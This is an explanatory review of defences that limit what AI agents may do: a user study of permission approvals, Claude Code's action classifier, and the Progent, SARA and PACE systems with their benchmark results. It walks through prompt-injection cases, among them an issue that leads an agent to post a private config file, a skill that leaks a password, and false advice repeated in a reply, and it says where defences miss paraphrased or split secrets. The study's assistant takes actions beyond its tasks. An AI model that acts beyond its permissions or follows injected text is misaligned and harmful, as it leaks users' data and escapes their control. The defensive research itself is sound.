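People judge actions better when prompts are fewer and in plain language, but they still approve many that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the tasks the participants had set, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40%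 of those seven. No attacker was involved, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful.

Another group in the study set standing rules before the assistant began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that decided case by case. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unwanted action, they approved it two times in three. The recruitment slightly weakens Yan's comparison, because the participants who joined later all went into the group with standing rules.

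Anthropic responded by letting a model make most of the decisions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have sent each tool call to a classifier, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote to find its weaknesses. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

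### Rules for each tool in Progent

Fixed rules don't get tired, and an attacker cannot persuade them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. Suppose the maintainer asks the triage agent to answer the question in issue 41 from the project's documentation. In Progent's notation, the rules might be:

```
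allow read_issue   when { number == 41 }
allow read_file    when { path match "^docs/[a-z-]+[.]md$" }
allow post_comment when { number == 41 }
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It also supports rules that forbid calls, and these take priority.

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read issue 41 | Allow |
| Read `docs/export.md` | Allow |
| Read `config/deploy.yml` | Block, because the path does not match |
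| Comment on issue 41 | Allow, whatever the comment contains |
| Comment on issue 12 | Block, because the number does not match |

The OAuth scope `files:read` would have allowed both files. Progent can be stricter because its rules apply to a single task.

Few users would write such rules for every request, so a language model writes them from the request and the list of tools before the agent sees any outside text. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, these initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

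The agent may later learn something that calls for different rules. If the documentation does not answer the question, it may need to read a source file. The model can then propose a new policy, but by this time it has read tool outputs and an attacker may have influenced it. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

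which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks this for all possible arguments. Any other change needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates did.

An injected instruction therefore cannot silently give the agent new permissions. But the maintainer would get the same kind of request whether the agent needed a source file to answer the question or a stranger had told it to open the private configuration file. Progent can also avoid these requests by automatically approving all permission expansions, which gives up some security, or refusing them all, which prevents the agent from completing some tasks.

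In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion. The attack success rate was still only 1.0% on AgentDojo, and it fell from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. These results show that attacks rarely deceived the model writing the policies, but they do not test the guarantee about new permissions, because the simulated user never refused any. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

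Progent's protection also depends on correct rules, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. In the example, the simpler pattern `docs/.*` would also match a path that starts in the documentation folder and then leads out of it.

Most published results for checks outside the model come from tests using attacks written before the defence existed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack designed against Progent did no better than a standard one. However, it tested only one such attack, on a small model, and stronger ones remain untested.

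### Separating suggestion from permission

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, published in August 2026, distinguishes between suggesting an action and permitting it. An email address in a contact list is ordinary data, but a tool output containing a request to forward a report to that address suggests an action. The agent may forward the report only if the user's request independently supports it.

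The system, called SARA, keeps three records:

- A contract, which a language model derives from the user's request. It lists the permitted operations, the objects and recipients they may affect, and any values the user supplied.
- Suggestions found in tool outputs. A separate model call reads each output without the user's request and reports whether the text urges an action, with the tool and arguments it implies. SARA does not remove the text or assume that it is hostile.
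- The calls that SARA has allowed and that succeeded, with their results.

Once a tool output has suggested an action, every later call with side effects must pass three tests. The operation must fall within the contract. Anything the call depends on must come from earlier successful calls that served the task. Each argument must have support from the request, those earlier results or a harmless default.

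Another rule stops suggestions from gaining authority through repetition. Suppose issue 41 contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address, and the agent later finds the same address in a legitimate result, such as a contact list. SARA still treats the address as a suggestion unless the user's request supports it. Without this rule, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%.

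| Model and benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SARA | Utility without attacks, undefended | Utility without attacks, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.06% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.17% | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.62% | 87.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.63% | 79.0% | 67.1% |

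CaMeL had a lower attack success rate in three of these four settings, but it lost between 16 and 40 percentage points of utility, compared with 6 to 12 for SARA. SARA's record of successful calls accounts for part of the difference. Removing it lowered utility under attack on AgentDojo from 63.4% to 53.5%, because SARA could no longer confirm where file identifiers and similar values came from. With GPT-4o-mini, SARA used about twice as many input tokens as the undefended agent.

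SARA offers no formal guarantee, since language models make its main judgements. The model call that looks for suggestions is a particular weak point because SARA lets tool calls through without a full review until it finds one. An instruction disguised as a plain fact could therefore avoid all three tests.

### Why vetting a tool beforehand is not enough

Checking every call takes time and tokens, but *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that skipping the check for tools that someone has already reviewed is not always justified. Its example is a skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions, for sending email. The code always calls `send_email(body)`, and the instructions tell the model what to put in the body. A safe version gives a fixed template, while a malicious version with the same code and interface tells the model to include a password from its context.

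Let K₀ be the safe version and K₁ the malicious one. Suppose a reviewer's decision g depends only on some evidence J, such as an analysis of the code. The argument has three steps:

1. The evidence is the same for both versions, so J(K₀) = J(K₁).
2. The decisions must then be the same, so g(K₀) = g(K₁).
3. If the reviewer drops the later check for K₀, the check also disappears for K₁, which can then leak the password. A reviewer who must never allow such a leak therefore has to keep the check for both.

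The proof applies only when the evidence is the same for both versions and an attacker can create a situation in which the malicious one leaks. A reviewer who reads the instructions might spot the difference here. But if the review relies on software to extract what the instructions do, an attacker may be able to reword them so that the software reports the same result for both versions. The host can inspect the actual body of the email just before it goes out.

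### How PACE checks a call

Li and colleagues' system, Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement (PACE), makes its decision at that point. It derives permissions only from the user's authenticated request and limits each permission's purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. Nothing the model writes or a tool returns can create or widen a permission.

PACE also builds a graph of where data came from and where it went. Suppose a hostile instruction in issue 41 has led the agent to read the private configuration file and propose posting its contents. PACE handles the proposal as follows:

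1. It freezes the arguments so that they cannot change during the check.
2. It compares each argument with values from earlier tool outputs. The comment's body matches the file, so PACE links them in the graph.
3. It uses a description of the tool, written in advance, to list the call's effects. Here the effect is to publish text where anyone can read it.
4. A path check looks for a route through the graph from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, and proposes a way to cut it.
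5. An effect check compares each effect with the permissions from the request. It covers nine conditions, including confidentiality, budget and whether the permission is still current.
6. PACE runs, changes or blocks the call and records what happened.

In this case the route is short:

```
private file → body of the comment → post_comment → public text
```

PACE cannot undo the earlier read, so it can cut the route only at the current call. Let A\* be the set of arguments that carry risky data, and let t be the link from the call to its effect. A set of cuts S closes every route exactly when

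t ∈ S or A\* ⊆ S.

PACE must either stop the call or deal with every risky argument. If a tool takes a title and a body and both contain private data, removing only the body is not enough.

The effect check then tests whether the maintainer's request allows what the call would do. This can distinguish calls with similar origins, such as a reply to issue 41 and a comment on another project, which may both draw on the same stranger's text. Argument-level systems such as PACT also check origins, and FIDES checks labels on the whole context, but PACE combines origins with permissions derived from the particular request.

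### PACE's results

Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on eight benchmarks and three models. The results had 79 eligible columns, each for one group of attacks on one model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 columns and tied for the lowest in 14, while another defence had a lower rate in the other three. Its utility on the full benchmarks was never more than three percentage points below that of the undefended agent. The table gives some results for GPT-5.6-luna, using the most successful group of attacks in each case.

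| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, PACE | Utility, undefended | Utility, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| AgentDyn | 19.5% | 0% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| ASB | 81.1% | 8.8% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| WASP, on web tasks | 4.8% | 0% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| InjecAgent, stronger attacks | 50.5% | 30.8% | – | – |

The comparisons with rival systems need some caution. In these tests, 28.1% of AgentDojo attacks on CaMeL succeeded with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36.1% with GPT-5.6-luna, whereas the other published tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo found rates at or close to zero. Progent also did much worse than in its own evaluation. On PASB, a benchmark for personal assistants, 62.5% to 80% of attacks succeeded against it. Either the attacks were much harder to stop or the rival systems were not set up as their developers intended.

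Li and colleagues also tested PACE against an attacker that could revise its text in response to PACE's decisions. The attacker pursued 30 goals that the user's request did not permit, achieving 21 against the undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

In a test of PACE's parts on 1,167 cases, either check alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 37.4% to zero. The path check did so by blocking nearly everything, which cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%, while utility with only the effect check was 64.6%. On PASB, the path check alone let 31.0% of attacks succeed, while the effect check stopped them all. The complete system halved utility on AgentDyn in this smaller set of cases, from 66.7% to 33.3%, so the three-point figure does not hold for every mix of tasks.

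Li and colleagues' guarantees don't cover the version of PACE they tested. The guarantees require PACE to keep every cut it has made and to check a call again after changing it. In the tested version, a call that the path check would block still runs if the effect check approves it. It can also repair a call and run it without another check, and it lets some low-impact calls through even if they fail certain conditions. These exceptions explain how the tested version stays useful when the path check alone is so restrictive. Nobody has published results for the stricter version, which might block a large share of legitimate work.

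### Permitted actions with harmful values

Suppose issue 41 describes a connection error and falsely states that the project's developers recommend turning off certificate checks. The agent believes this and repeats it in its public reply. The maintainer asked for a reply, the agent used the right tool on the right issue, and the comment contains nothing private. Progent would allow the call. SARA and PACE probably would too, because the false claim doesn't instruct the agent to do anything and the maintainer's request covers the call's effect. A maintainer who reviewed the comment would have to know that the advice was wrong to catch the error.

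According to Shi and colleagues, Progent cannot stop an attacker from persuading an agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. They add that it cannot prevent attacks that change only the text of the agent's answer, since these involve no tool call.

A vague request such as "deal with the new issues" makes the problem worse, because a model deriving permissions from it has to allow comments on all of those issues, and perhaps edits and labels too.

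Some harmful calls also get through because the host cannot detect the connection. PACE can detect certain re-encoded copies of a secret, but not a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split across several comments. Each of those comments might look harmless to a person too. PACE also relies on its description of each tool's effects. If the comment tool emails everyone who follows the issue and the description omits this, PACE will not check the emails.

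Progent, SARA and PACE also trust the user's request, so if the maintainer pastes a stranger's message into it, all three may derive permissions from the stranger's words.
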